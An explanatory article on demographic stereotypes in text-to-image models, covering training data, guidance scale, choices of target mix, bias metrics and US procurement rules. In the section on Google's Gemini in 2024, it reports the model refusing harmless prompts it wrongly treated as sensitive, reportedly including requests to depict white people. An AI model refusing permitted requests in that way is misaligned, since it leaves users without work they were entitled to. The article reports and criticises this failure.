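# Reducing demographic stereotypes in text-to-image models, and what it costs in following the prompt

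## How an image generator fills in what the prompt leaves out

A text-to-image model is a machine learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL·E and GPT Image models, and Google's Gemini image models, nicknamed Nano Banana. People use them for advertisements, websites, stock photos and teaching material, among other things.

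A short prompt leaves out most of the detail in a picture. Someone who types "a photo of a firefighter" doesn't specify the firefighter's gender, skin colour or age, but a realistic photo has to show a person with all three. The model fills in whatever the prompt omits, often with a stereotype.

A prompt that includes a person is neutral about an attribute if it leaves that attribute unstated, and explicit if it names it. For example, *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs the neutral prompt "A person sprinting on a track field" with the explicit prompt "A Black person sprinting on a track field". A prompt can also be both, as "a woman mover" is explicit about gender and neutral about race. A model's default is what it tends to draw for a neutral prompt.

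### From words to a picture

Most current models combine several parts. *FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) lists three that are trained separately: a text encoder, a component that compresses images, and a backbone that generates the image. Each part learned from different data, so each can add its own associations.

The text encoder first turns the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Similar texts get similar numbers. Stereotypes can enter at this step, before any picture exists. If the word "nurse" appears mostly with photos of women in the encoder's training data, the encoder will place its embedding closer to that of "woman".

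The backbone then makes the picture, in many models by diffusion. Developers mix random noise into real images and train a network to predict the noise, given the caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the embedding. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 such steps in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

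Other models are autoregressive, which means they build their output piece by piece, basing each new piece on the ones before it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as autoregressive, with one neural network handling text, sound and images. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the image generation built into that network with OpenAI's earlier DALL·E 3 series.

Either way, the result is one draw from a large set of pictures that would all fit the prompt. Sakurai and Sato write this as a mixture:

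$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_{z} p(x \mid z, y)\; p(z \mid y)$$

Here *y* is the prompt, *x* is the picture and *z* is an attribute the prompt may leave open, such as gender. The term *p(z | y)* is the share of pictures generated from the prompt that have each value of *z*. An explicit prompt is supposed to fix *z*. A neutral prompt leaves it open, but a clear photo of a face usually can't, so the model's own proportions determine how often each value appears.

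For the prompt "A portrait photo of a firefighter", Sakurai and Sato show nine images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, all of white men. Nine is a small sample, but if the model drew women half the time, a set of nine would be all men about once in 512 tries. The fault is in the proportions, which are visible only over many images, rather than in any single picture.

### Why the same kind of person keeps turning up

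The proportions come largely from the training data. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label almost 200 million people in it. About 42% looked like men and 35% like women. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. For more than half, the classifier found no clear sign of race or ethnicity.

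The number of people from each group in the training data matters less than which words they appear with. Girrbach and colleagues took words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and measured how often LAION-400M images with each word in the caption showed women. They then generated 100 images per word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A straight-line fit from the shares in LAION-400M predicted about 64% of the variation in the models' gender shares, although the models had trained on a related collection rather than on LAION-400M itself. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

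Seshadri, Singh and Elazar compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training data and found that the model seemed to exaggerate gender stereotypes. According to *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025), much of the apparent exaggeration arose because the training captions were detailed, while the test prompts were short and gender-neutral. Accounting for this difference removed most of the exaggeration, but not all of it.

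Some of what remains may come from a setting called classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (*c*) and once with an empty prompt (∅), and then pushes in the direction of the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The number *w* is the guidance scale. At *w* = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values exaggerate whatever the prompt adds. The default is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2, a newer open model, according to *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

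In theory, guidance samples pictures in proportion to *p(x) p(c | x)^w*, which favours pictures that strongly match the prompt. Suppose a model's pictures are half men and half women when there is no prompt, and that it gives "lawyer" twice the probability for a picture of a man as for a picture of a woman. With *w* = 1, two lawyers in three are men. Raising the guidance setting *w* to 4, without retraining the model, makes the odds 2⁴ to 1, so 94% are men.

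Real models shift less than this. Kim and colleagues generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales, and on FLUX.2 the gap between the highest and lowest share of women averaged 15.9 percentage points. For occupations where most US workers are men, stronger guidance increased the male share in 96% of the FLUX.2 cases they tested, but where most workers are women, it increased the female share in only 40%. They attribute this difference to the model's pictures for an empty prompt, which lean female. Guidance subtracts that baseline, so it tends to push towards men.

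Lowering the guidance scale involves a trade-off. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes guidance as making images sharper and closer to the prompt while suppressing the rarer kinds of image. Guidance also doesn't fully account for the stereotypes. Rahman and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made lawyers look strongly masculine and librarians strongly feminine at every scale they tested. The number of denoising steps also has some effect. When Roos and colleagues varied it for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of images that fitted the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%.

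### What the defaults look like

The best-known demonstration is by Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (preprint 2022, conference paper 2023). They gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, and generated 100 images for each. By their measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the US workforce.

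Bianchi and colleagues classified the generated faces by race using CLIP rather than human judges. CLIP represents images and text in the same numerical space and is also a core part of Stable Diffusion. From photos of people who had stated their own race, they computed an average CLIP representation for each of three groups (white, Black and Asian), then assigned each generated face to the group with the nearest average. Every face had to go into one of these groups, with no "unclear" option, so the 99% is better read as "almost all" than as an exact count.

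The 56% figure is also limited because, as Roos and colleagues point out, a comparison with the workforce cannot show whether a model exaggerated its training data or just copied it. That distinction matters more to a developer deciding what to repair than to someone looking at the pictures.

Later versions of Stable Diffusion have not improved steadily. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four generations of the model on 20 occupations. In every generation, 97% to 100% of the programmers in the images were male, whereas about 22% of US programmers are women. The average gender skew rose over the first three versions, then returned to about its original level in the fourth.

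Commercial models have strong defaults too. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images with GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from four plain prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of the people from each model as white. 71% of GPT's people looked like men, while 94% of Gemini's looked like women. A small change in wording could reverse the gender result, as GPT drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" but women 72.5% of the time for "someone". The newer GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 both scored above 3 on a 0–5 stereotype scale when Dai and colleagues tested them with prompts chosen to elicit stereotypes.

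These figures all measure who appears and how often. The way those people are portrayed can cause a separate harm. Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew "a terrorist" with brown skin, dark hair and a beard, and often drew "an Ethiopian man" as malnourished. When asked for an African man and his mansion, it still produced a simple hut or a broken-down building. Balestrio cites work by Ghosh and Caliskan that documented sexualised portrayals in Stable Diffusion's images of women from non-Western regions.

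Correcting how often each demographic group appears does not remove bias in how an image generator portrays them. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, using prompts that named the person's race or nationality so that how often each group appeared was not a factor. They tested 27 image generators and scored the faces with three automated measures of attractiveness. Faces from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people had the three lowest scores on every measure.

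The scoring tools might be biased towards white faces, so the researchers also ran them on photos of real people. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photos and 0.61 in the generated images, so part of the gap in the generated images came from the generators. A developer could therefore achieve an even mix of people and still present some groups less favourably than others.

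Training data is one plausible source of the uglier associations. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues found that people who looked Middle Eastern appeared in images with crime-related captions about three times as often as expected from their share of the dataset. People who looked Black appeared in them about 50% more often than expected.

### Where a developer can step in

When someone requests an image through a chatbot, a language model may first rewrite the request, often into a longer and more detailed prompt. Safety filters then check the prompt, the image model generates a picture, and the picture goes through a final check before the user sees it.

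OpenAI has published parts of its own chain. In its safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI says that classifiers screen each request and refuse those that break its policies before they reach the image model. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, it describes a separate monitoring model that checks all text and images going into the image tool, then the finished picture, and can block the inputs or the picture.

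A developer who wants to reduce stereotypes can act at six points, some of them long before a user types anything.

| Point | What the developer changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The images and captions the model learns from | Control of training |
| Weights | The trained network, through further training or direct edits | The model itself |
| Prompt | The words that reach the image model | Only the ability to send prompts |
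| Embeddings | The numbers that represent the prompt, for example by shifting them towards "female" | The model's internals |
| Sampling | The guidance scale, the empty prompt used in guidance, or the number of steps | The generation code |
| Output | Which finished images reach the user | Only the images |

The last column matters in practice because a company that builds on someone else's closed model can usually do little more than rewrite prompts and discard images. The model's developer can use all six points.

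Early efforts to reduce stereotypes had narrow effects. OpenAI filtered and rebalanced DALL·E's training data before releasing the model widely. Bianchi and colleagues then found a range of skin tones in its pictures of people at work, which they attributed to OpenAI's safeguards. But the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting" produced a picture in which the visibly disabled person seemed to be listening to someone else, and "a happy couple" still produced only couples who appeared to be straight.

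The output check can catch a demeaning picture, but it cannot catch a skewed default by looking at one image at a time. If the generator draws nine firefighters and all of them are white men, each picture is acceptable on its own, and the skew is visible only across the set.

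## Deciding which prompts to change, and toward what mix

To correct a skewed default, a developer needs a target distribution, which is the mix of people that a developer or user wants to see across many images of one neutral prompt. Some prompts shouldn't have a target because they already determine who belongs in the picture, so the developer should sort the prompts before choosing a mix.

### Open and closed prompts

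The prompt "a doctor" is open because doctors can be of any gender or race, and neither the wording nor the setting specifies which the user has in mind.

The prompt "a Black woman doctor" specifies race and gender, so a picture of anyone else is a mistake. It leaves age open.

"The founding fathers" is closed by context because, although the phrase doesn't name a race, it refers to a known group of eighteenth-century American politicians who were all white men. A system that checks only for missing demographic words would treat this prompt like "a doctor" and wrongly diversify the people shown.

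Google has stated similar aims. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, wrote that people who ask for football players, or for someone walking a dog, may want to see a range of people. He also wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

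A prompt's words can also conflict with its context, as in "a Black founding father". In its 2025 documentation for GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI expects the model to follow any attributes the user specifies, even if the picture is then historically inaccurate. This seems right, since a person who types such a prompt probably knows the history and wants the picture for a play or a satire.

Context often makes some people more likely without ruling others out, so a prompt that gives a surname should still have a target mix, adjusted for that name. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses prompts that give a surname, a place or an occupation, and compares the generated people with US Census data. "Person with the last name Chen" doesn't name a race, but most Americans called Chen are Asian. For "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", every model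 came close to the census mix. Changing the group shown in fewer than one picture in ten would have matched it exactly. But Google's Imagen 4 Fast drew too few Black Americans for every prompt where their census share was above 5%.

"A medieval king" is harder to classify, especially if the user is designing a fantasy game. "King" more or less settles the gender. "Medieval" makes many English speakers think of Europe, but Mali and Korea also had kings then, and history doesn't settle the race of a king who rules an invented country. If a teacher typed the same words for a lesson on the Norman Conquest, the context would settle the king's race.

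The answer depends on information outside the prompt, such as what the user said earlier in the conversation. Without it, one workable rule is to add no demographic variety when the prompt names a person, event or nation, and to add some when it gives only a period. The game designer then gets some variety to choose from, and the teacher can add "of England". The rule will sometimes be wrong, and a teacher who doesn't add that may get a picture that misleads the class.

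Even for prompts about real history, the correct demographic mix may be hard to look up. *Synthetic History* (2025), a benchmark of how image models depict the past, covers many activities and periods, and its researchers concluded that they could not reliably establish a factual demographic baseline for all of them. They instead used a language model's estimates of who would plausibly have been present, which they described as a coarse approximation. The founding fathers are an easy case because they are a short list of named people, but the mix for "farmers in the eighteenth century" has to be estimated. A developer who allows too narrow a range of people for that prompt may replace one stereotype with another.

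### Possible targets for open prompts

The simplest policy is to accept whatever mix the model learned from its training data. Nobody at the company then has to decide how many doctors should be women, and the pictures reflect what people published. But choices by photographers, website owners and whoever filtered the collection shaped that mix. Guidance can also shift the proportions away from those in the training data, so a developer who wanted this mix would have to measure and enforce it like any other.

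**Real-world statistics.** Anyone can check a statistical target against a published source, and a set of pictures that matches it gives viewers an accurate impression. The developer still has to choose a country and a year. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system in which a language model looks up the figures. Its example for "a doctor" is 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, which would be wrong for doctors in Japan or Nigeria.

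Many prompts describe groups for which there are no demographic statistics, such as happy people. Where figures do exist, they may be a poor guide. Nizam and Davis decided against using arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime", or poverty rates for "someone struggling financially", because such numbers partly reflect systemic factors such as how the police operate. They instead set equal shares of six skin types as the target. Without correction, the model they tested drew mostly darker-skinned people for the crime prompts.

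Matching the real workforce can also preserve the pattern that a model's developer hoped to change. In the census comparison, the models were fairly accurate for "software developer", partly because they drew few Black and Hispanic people, and few Black and Hispanic people work in the field. That suits an article about the technology workforce, but a school that wants a poster to attract new applicants would probably want to show more of them.

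A target of **equal shares** needs no outside data and treats no group as the standard person, but each group's share depends on which list of groups is used. Three bands of skin tone would each get 33% of the pictures, while the seven racial categories of FairFace, a widely used face classifier, would each get 14%. Splitting one of those seven categories in two would lower the share of each of the other six.

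Balancing each attribute separately can also leave some combinations of attributes unrepresented. A set of 50 Black men and 50 white women is half Black and half female but contains no Black women. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) proposes comparing the images with whatever mix the user considers right and measuring the largest gap across all the groups of interest, including such combinations.

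The main objection to equal shares is that they can mislead. Women are a minority of US programmers, but someone who sees them in half the pictures of programmers could reasonably conclude that the profession has no shortage of women.

OpenAI eventually aims to match its images for neutral prompts more closely to each user's location. A clinic in Seoul that wants a picture of a doctor for its website probably doesn't want the American demographic mix. However, the user's location isn't always the location of the picture, and a travel agent in Oslo may be illustrating a trip to Kenya. Localisation can also bring back a single default. Where one group makes up 95% of the population, minorities would rarely see anyone like themselves in the images.

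One option is to let users choose the mix, since the person typing the prompt knows what the picture is for. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) argues for user control partly because some automatic methods had been criticized for overdoing diversity. Nizam and Davis also let users set the target, and argue that this at least makes the choice visible and open to challenge. They acknowledge that someone could use the same control to exclude a group. A more ordinary problem is that many people will never change the setting, so the developer still has to choose a default.

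**Some variety, with no fixed ratio,** is close to OpenAI's current position. The company wants a relevant range of people rather than only the most common kind, and doesn't consider any single balance correct, so it has no exact percentage to defend. But this target is very easy to meet. One of OpenAI's measures counts a prompt as varied if 20 images generated from it show more than one value of an attribute, so 19 men and one woman would pass. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generation with prompts for groups of people, every prompt passed on race, although 64% of the people looked white.

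### One hundred nurses

The choice of target affects how many pictures a developer has to change. Suppose a model draws 98 women and 2 men in 100 images of "a nurse", and 88% of nurses in the chosen country are women. (These numbers are illustrative.) Assume the "some variety" target requires at least one man in every 20 pictures on average.

| Target | Women | Men | Pictures changed | Chance that four pictures all show women |
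|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's default) | 98 | 2 | 0 | 92% |
| Some variety | 95 | 5 | 3 | 81% |
| National workforce | 88 | 12 | 10 | 60% |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 48 | 6% |

The last column matters because people usually see only a handful of images. It assumes that the model generates each image independently. Even if the model matched the workforce, 60% of users who asked for four nurses would see only women, and many of them would think nothing had changed. Only equal shares would make a visible difference to most users.

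Equal shares also require nearly five times as many changes as the workforce target, and each change could introduce an error elsewhere in the picture, such as in the uniform or the setting. The workforce target itself depends on the country. If 60% of a country's nurses were women, the target would be 60 women and 40 men, and the developer would have to change 38 pictures instead of 10.

Some variety is a reasonable minimum for a general-purpose product, since it needs the fewest changes and doesn't commit the developer to a disputed number. But a mix with only one man in 20 still leaves a stereotype that users will notice. A company making pictures for a known purpose can set a more ambitious target, because it can tell whether accuracy or balance matters more.

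### What happened with Gemini

Overcorrection means adding demographic variety where the prompt's words or context rule it out. The best-known case came from Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Google had recently added image generation to the chatbot, including pictures of people, using a model called Imagen 2.

Users soon found historically inaccurate images, such as Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and there were complaints that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and published its explanation the next day. The feature had been available for about three weeks.

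Raghavan described two faults in that explanation. One was that Google's tuning, meant to show a range of people because the feature's users live all over the world, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". In other words, Gemini treated prompts closed by context as if they were open.

The other fault was that the model had, over time, become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. If it did refuse requests for white people, as users reported, it was failing on prompts that should be the easiest to get right, because the user has already specified the group.

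Tests for overcorrection need to count refusals as well as wrong pictures, because better historical accuracy would not have fixed the refusals. A model could be trained to depict Vikings accurately and still refuse the prompt "a white veterinarian with a dog".

Raghavan's post doesn't explain how the tuning worked, so it is unclear whether Google had changed the model itself, the prompts that reached it, or both. That affects how other developers can avoid the same mistake. If a language model adds the variety by editing prompts, the developer can instruct it to leave historical requests alone. If the variety comes from the image model's training, the developer may have to retrain it.

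Google immediately responded by switching off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. That stopped the bad images, but it also blocked prompts for a doctor or a dog walker, where a range of people would have been welcome.

### How much accuracy diversity instructions cost

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how often such errors happen, which a few viral pictures can't show. Their paper, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, covers two image models, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. They had hoped to include Gemini, but Google had already stopped it from generating pictures of people.

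The researchers compiled a list of 756 groups that took part in historical events, 600 to test race and 156 to test gender. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders took part in each group and which were most common. Two people checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

For each group, the researchers asked the image models for the faces of representative people. They asked once without mentioning diversity, and again with each of two added instructions. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups). The other said that anyone could have the role, whatever their skin colour or race. FairFace then sorted the faces into its seven racial categories.

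One score is the percentage of the seven categories that the image correctly includes or omits. If the records show only white people and the image contains white, Black and East Asian faces, the model gets five of the seven right, or 71%. The researchers also compared the number of racial groups in the image with the number in the records. The table gives the results for DALL-E 3, with this second measure converted from a percentage into a number of groups.

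| Prompt given to DALL-E 3 | Categories correct | Extra racial groups per image, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Anyone can have the role | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| "From diverse racial groups", plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Anyone can have the role, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The instructions lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy by about eight percentage points. Stable Diffusion's accuracy, which started at 63.7%, fell by three to five points. Wan and colleagues found that the instructions increased racial diversity in 54.7% of the race cases for DALL-E 3. Accuracy also fell in nearly two thirds of those, or about 35% of all the race cases.

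The image models followed the edited prompts they were given. When a developer adds "from diverse racial groups" to a prompt about the founding fathers, variety becomes part of the request even though the user never asked for it. Prompt fidelity therefore has to be measured against the user's own words, not the edited version.

Even without a diversity instruction, DALL-E 3 was wrong about more than a third of the categories and drew too many racial groups. Some of this error may come from FairFace misreading generated faces, but removing the instruction still would not have made the pictures accurate.

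Wan and colleagues supplied the missing context by having a language model take facts from Wikipedia passages about the people in question and add them to the image prompt, alongside the diversity instruction. This raised DALL-E 3's accuracy above its original level. Asking the language model to think step by step was less effective, with accuracy of 64.8% under one diversity instruction and 62.9% under the other. Even after stating in its reasoning that only men had taken part in an event, the model could still plan to include women.

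The test somewhat favored this remedy. The correct answers came from Wikipedia, and the remedy searched Wikipedia using the same method, so it had access to many of those answers. It would probably help less with events that Wikipedia covers badly.

The gender results are less reliable than the race results. One row of gender scores for DALL-E 3 is identical to a row for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying mistake. That row also affects the paper's headline average, an 11% fall in accuracy across race and gender.

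*Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found the same trade-off using DivBench, a benchmark that checks for both too little and too much diversity. Existing ways of adding diversity made the results for open prompts less uniform but often put implausible people into historical or cultural scenes. Adobe's Firefly, for example, produced more diverse pictures without enough regard for context. Methods that chose attributes to suit each prompt's context balanced diversity and plausibility better. Most of the image models still produced too little diversity.

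In a published test from March 2025, OpenAI gave its models prompts whose subjects should share certain attributes, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person", and measured how often the people in the images had them. DALL-E 3 scored 92%, and the newer image generation in GPT-4o scored 97%. OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to improve.

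DALL-E 3's 92% is consistent with the much lower figures from Wan and colleagues. OpenAI used only prompts with one expected answer and didn't add a diversity instruction to them. Wan and colleagues included events with several groups of participants, where a model has to get the whole combination right.

A model with strong stereotypes can also reach a high score more easily on a test like OpenAI's. A model that drew white men for every prompt would score perfectly on prompts about the founding fathers. The score needs to be read alongside results for open prompts, where DALL-E 3 did badly, with 90% of the people it drew looking white. DALL-E 3 drew too little variety for "a doctor" and sometimes too much for historical figures.

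### Rules for AI that the US government buys

Overcorrection became a political issue in the United States. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, cites among its reasons an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the founding fathers and Vikings in images. The order doesn't name a company, but the description resembles the complaints about Gemini.

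The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual requests, priority for historical accuracy, and acknowledgment of uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as such an ideology and defines it to include the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

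Image generators are covered less strictly than chatbots. The order defines a large language model as one that responds in natural language, which would leave out a stand-alone image generator. The White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued the implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It told agencies that buy image tools to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request.

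For language models, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, help for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They can also ask for the developer's standing instructions to the model and the results of its bias tests. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

The order's disclosure option may matter most to a developer that adds variety to open prompts. It lets companies meet the neutrality principle by being open about such judgments, for example by publishing their standing instructions. A published instruction to vary the people in pictures of doctors is therefore probably safer than a hidden one. Both documents clearly criticize changing the founding fathers, but neither sets a mix for "a doctor" or explains whether correcting a skewed default counts as manipulation or accuracy.

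The order's supporters reasonably argue that a government that relies on AI for information has good cause to reject tools that quietly alter historical facts. Gemini showed that this can happen in a major product. The order applies only to what the government buys, and it tells officials to avoid being too prescriptive and to let companies take different approaches.

Critics worry about who decides what counts as ideological. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) reported that the order encourages technology companies to censor their chatbots, and compared it with China's state-driven approach. A company that is unsure what counts as ideological may remove all its diversity measures to be safe, including those that only affect open prompts.

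Others think the enforcement is too weak. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim of unbiased AI but objects that companies can evaluate their own models. Agencies have to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and complaints about bad outputs may go to the company rather than the government.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, later used milder wording in a standard contract clause for AI, issued in autumn 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the agency had removed a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can still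 test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time.

Several critics of the earlier drafts welcomed the change. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, said the revisions reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that models should be tested for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the clause to pressure a company, though with less room to do so.

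The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The clause covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature, which could include an assistant that also makes pictures.

The Pentagon has kept closer to the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that a memo of 20 October gave the department's buyers template contract terms for enforcing the "Unbiased AI Principles" and reminded them that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. The executive order has no expiry date, but the Office of Management and Budget's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

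## Measuring who appears when the prompt does not say

To check whether a model meets its target mix, a developer has to count the people it draws. The usual method is to write a set of neutral prompts, generate many images from each, label how the people in them look, and summarise the labels.

The prompts should not hint at the attribute being measured. Balestrio left out occupations and settings, and added the word "photorealistic" to get realistic faces rather than cartoons. OpenAI tested DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025 with prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and for groups, such as "generate an image of three construction workers". Balestrio's prompts show how a model depicts people in general, while OpenAI's also reveal stereotypes about particular jobs.

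Generating more images makes the result more precise. If a model draws women half the time, a batch of 20 images will contain 6 to 14 women about 96% of the time. With 400 images, the number Balestrio generated for each prompt on each model, the share of women will fall between 45% and 55% about as often.

Labelling is hard because a generated person has no real gender or race to check the label against. Alvero and colleagues write that their labels for age, skin tone and body fat are descriptions of the images, "not of underlying people". A result such as "79% male" therefore means that a person or software labelled 79% of the generated people male based on how they looked.

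### Three ways to summarise the labels

A **class share** is the percentage of people who got a particular label. If 15 of 20 people look male, the male share is 75%.

**Normalised Shannon entropy** measures how evenly the labels are spread. With *K* possible labels, and *p*ₖ as the share of people who got label *k*, it is:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Labels that never occur add nothing to the sum. The result is 0 if everyone has the same label and 1 if all the labels are equally common. Entropy does not depend on which group is more common, so a set of images with 90% women and one with 90% men both score 0.47.

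The **frequency of heterogeneous outputs** is the share of prompts that produce more than one label across a fixed number of images. OpenAI used 20 images per prompt.

Entropy and heterogeneity measure variety, not whether the mix matches the developer's target. A developer who wants 88% women and 12% men has to compare the shares of women and men in the generated images with those figures.

### What OpenAI found

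OpenAI reported all three measures for both of its models. For class shares, the table gives only the largest group.

| Attribute | Prompts for | Model | Largest group | Entropy | Prompts with more than one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Individuals | DALL-E 3 | 86% male | 0.17 | 35% |
| Gender | Individuals | GPT-4o | 79% male | 0.27 | 46% |
| Gender | Groups | DALL-E 3 | 61% male | 0.82 | 95% |
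| Gender | Groups | GPT-4o | 56% male | 0.95 | 100% |
| Race | Individuals | DALL-E 3 | 90% white | 0.13 | 52% |
| Race | Individuals | GPT-4o | 67% white | 0.36 | 85% |
| Race | Groups | DALL-E 3 | 81% white | 0.27 | 80% |
| Race | Groups | GPT-4o | 64% white | 0.50 | 100% |
| Skin tone | Individuals | DALL-E 3 | 90% light | 0.18 | 61% |
| Skin tone | Individuals | GPT-4o | 59% light | 0.50 | 96% |
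| Skin tone | Groups | DALL-E 3 | 88% light | 0.26 | 89% |
| Skin tone | Groups | GPT-4o | 62% light | 0.61 | 100% |

GPT-4o produced more variety than DALL-E 3 on every row, and OpenAI concluded that it was less biased on all of the company's measures. In the pictures of individuals, the share who looked Black rose from 0% with DALL-E 3 to 19% with GPT-4o, but the share who looked East Asian fell from 7% to 2%. In the pictures of groups, the East Asian share fell from 13% to 4%. The shares of Southeast Asian people and of people with very dark skin rounded to 0% for both models.

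The gender figures for individuals look inconsistent at first. GPT-4o drew 79% men and 21% women, and the entropy of that split is:

$$-(0.79 \log_2 0.79 + 0.21 \log_2 0.21) \approx 0.74$$

OpenAI reported 0.27, probably because it calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. This method gives a much lower number if most prompts produce nearly all men or nearly all women.

Suppose a model draws 20 doctors, all men, and 20 nurses, all women. Pooling the 40 pictures gives an even split and an entropy of 1, the best possible score. But the entropy for each prompt is 0, so the average across prompts is also 0. The average is more informative here because someone who asks for a doctor will always get a man, however many women the model draws as nurses.

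The heterogeneity figure supports this reading. Only 46% of GPT-4o's prompts for individuals produced both genders. In the other 54%, all 20 pictures showed the same gender, which gives an entropy of 0. For the overall average to reach 0.27, the mixed prompts must average about 0.59, roughly the entropy of an 86–14 split, so even they usually produced many more pictures of one gender than the other.

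For race, by contrast, pooling GPT-4o's pictures of individuals gives an entropy of about 0.53 across OpenAI's seven racial categories, not far above the reported 0.36. This suggests that the model leaned towards white people for most prompts, rather than drawing different races for different jobs. A developer could reduce that lean with one general correction, but correcting gender would require opposite changes for doctors and nurses.

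### When one exception counts as variety

Because one exception is enough to pass the heterogeneity test, strongly skewed prompts often do. If a model draws men 95% of the time, the chance of getting at least one man and one woman in 20 independent pictures is:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} - 0.05^{20} \approx 0.64$$

So a prompt with a 95–5 split counts as heterogeneous in 64% of tests. The chance also depends heavily on the number of pictures.

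| True split | Entropy | Counts as mixed in 20 pictures | Counts as mixed in 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99–1 | 0.08 | 18% | 63% |
| 95–5 | 0.29 | 64% | 99% |
| 90–10 | 0.47 | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 80–20 | 0.72 | 99% | Almost 100% |

A developer could raise its heterogeneity score simply by generating more pictures, so scores from tests with different sample sizes aren't comparable. Entropy depends much less on sample size, although small samples make it slightly too low.

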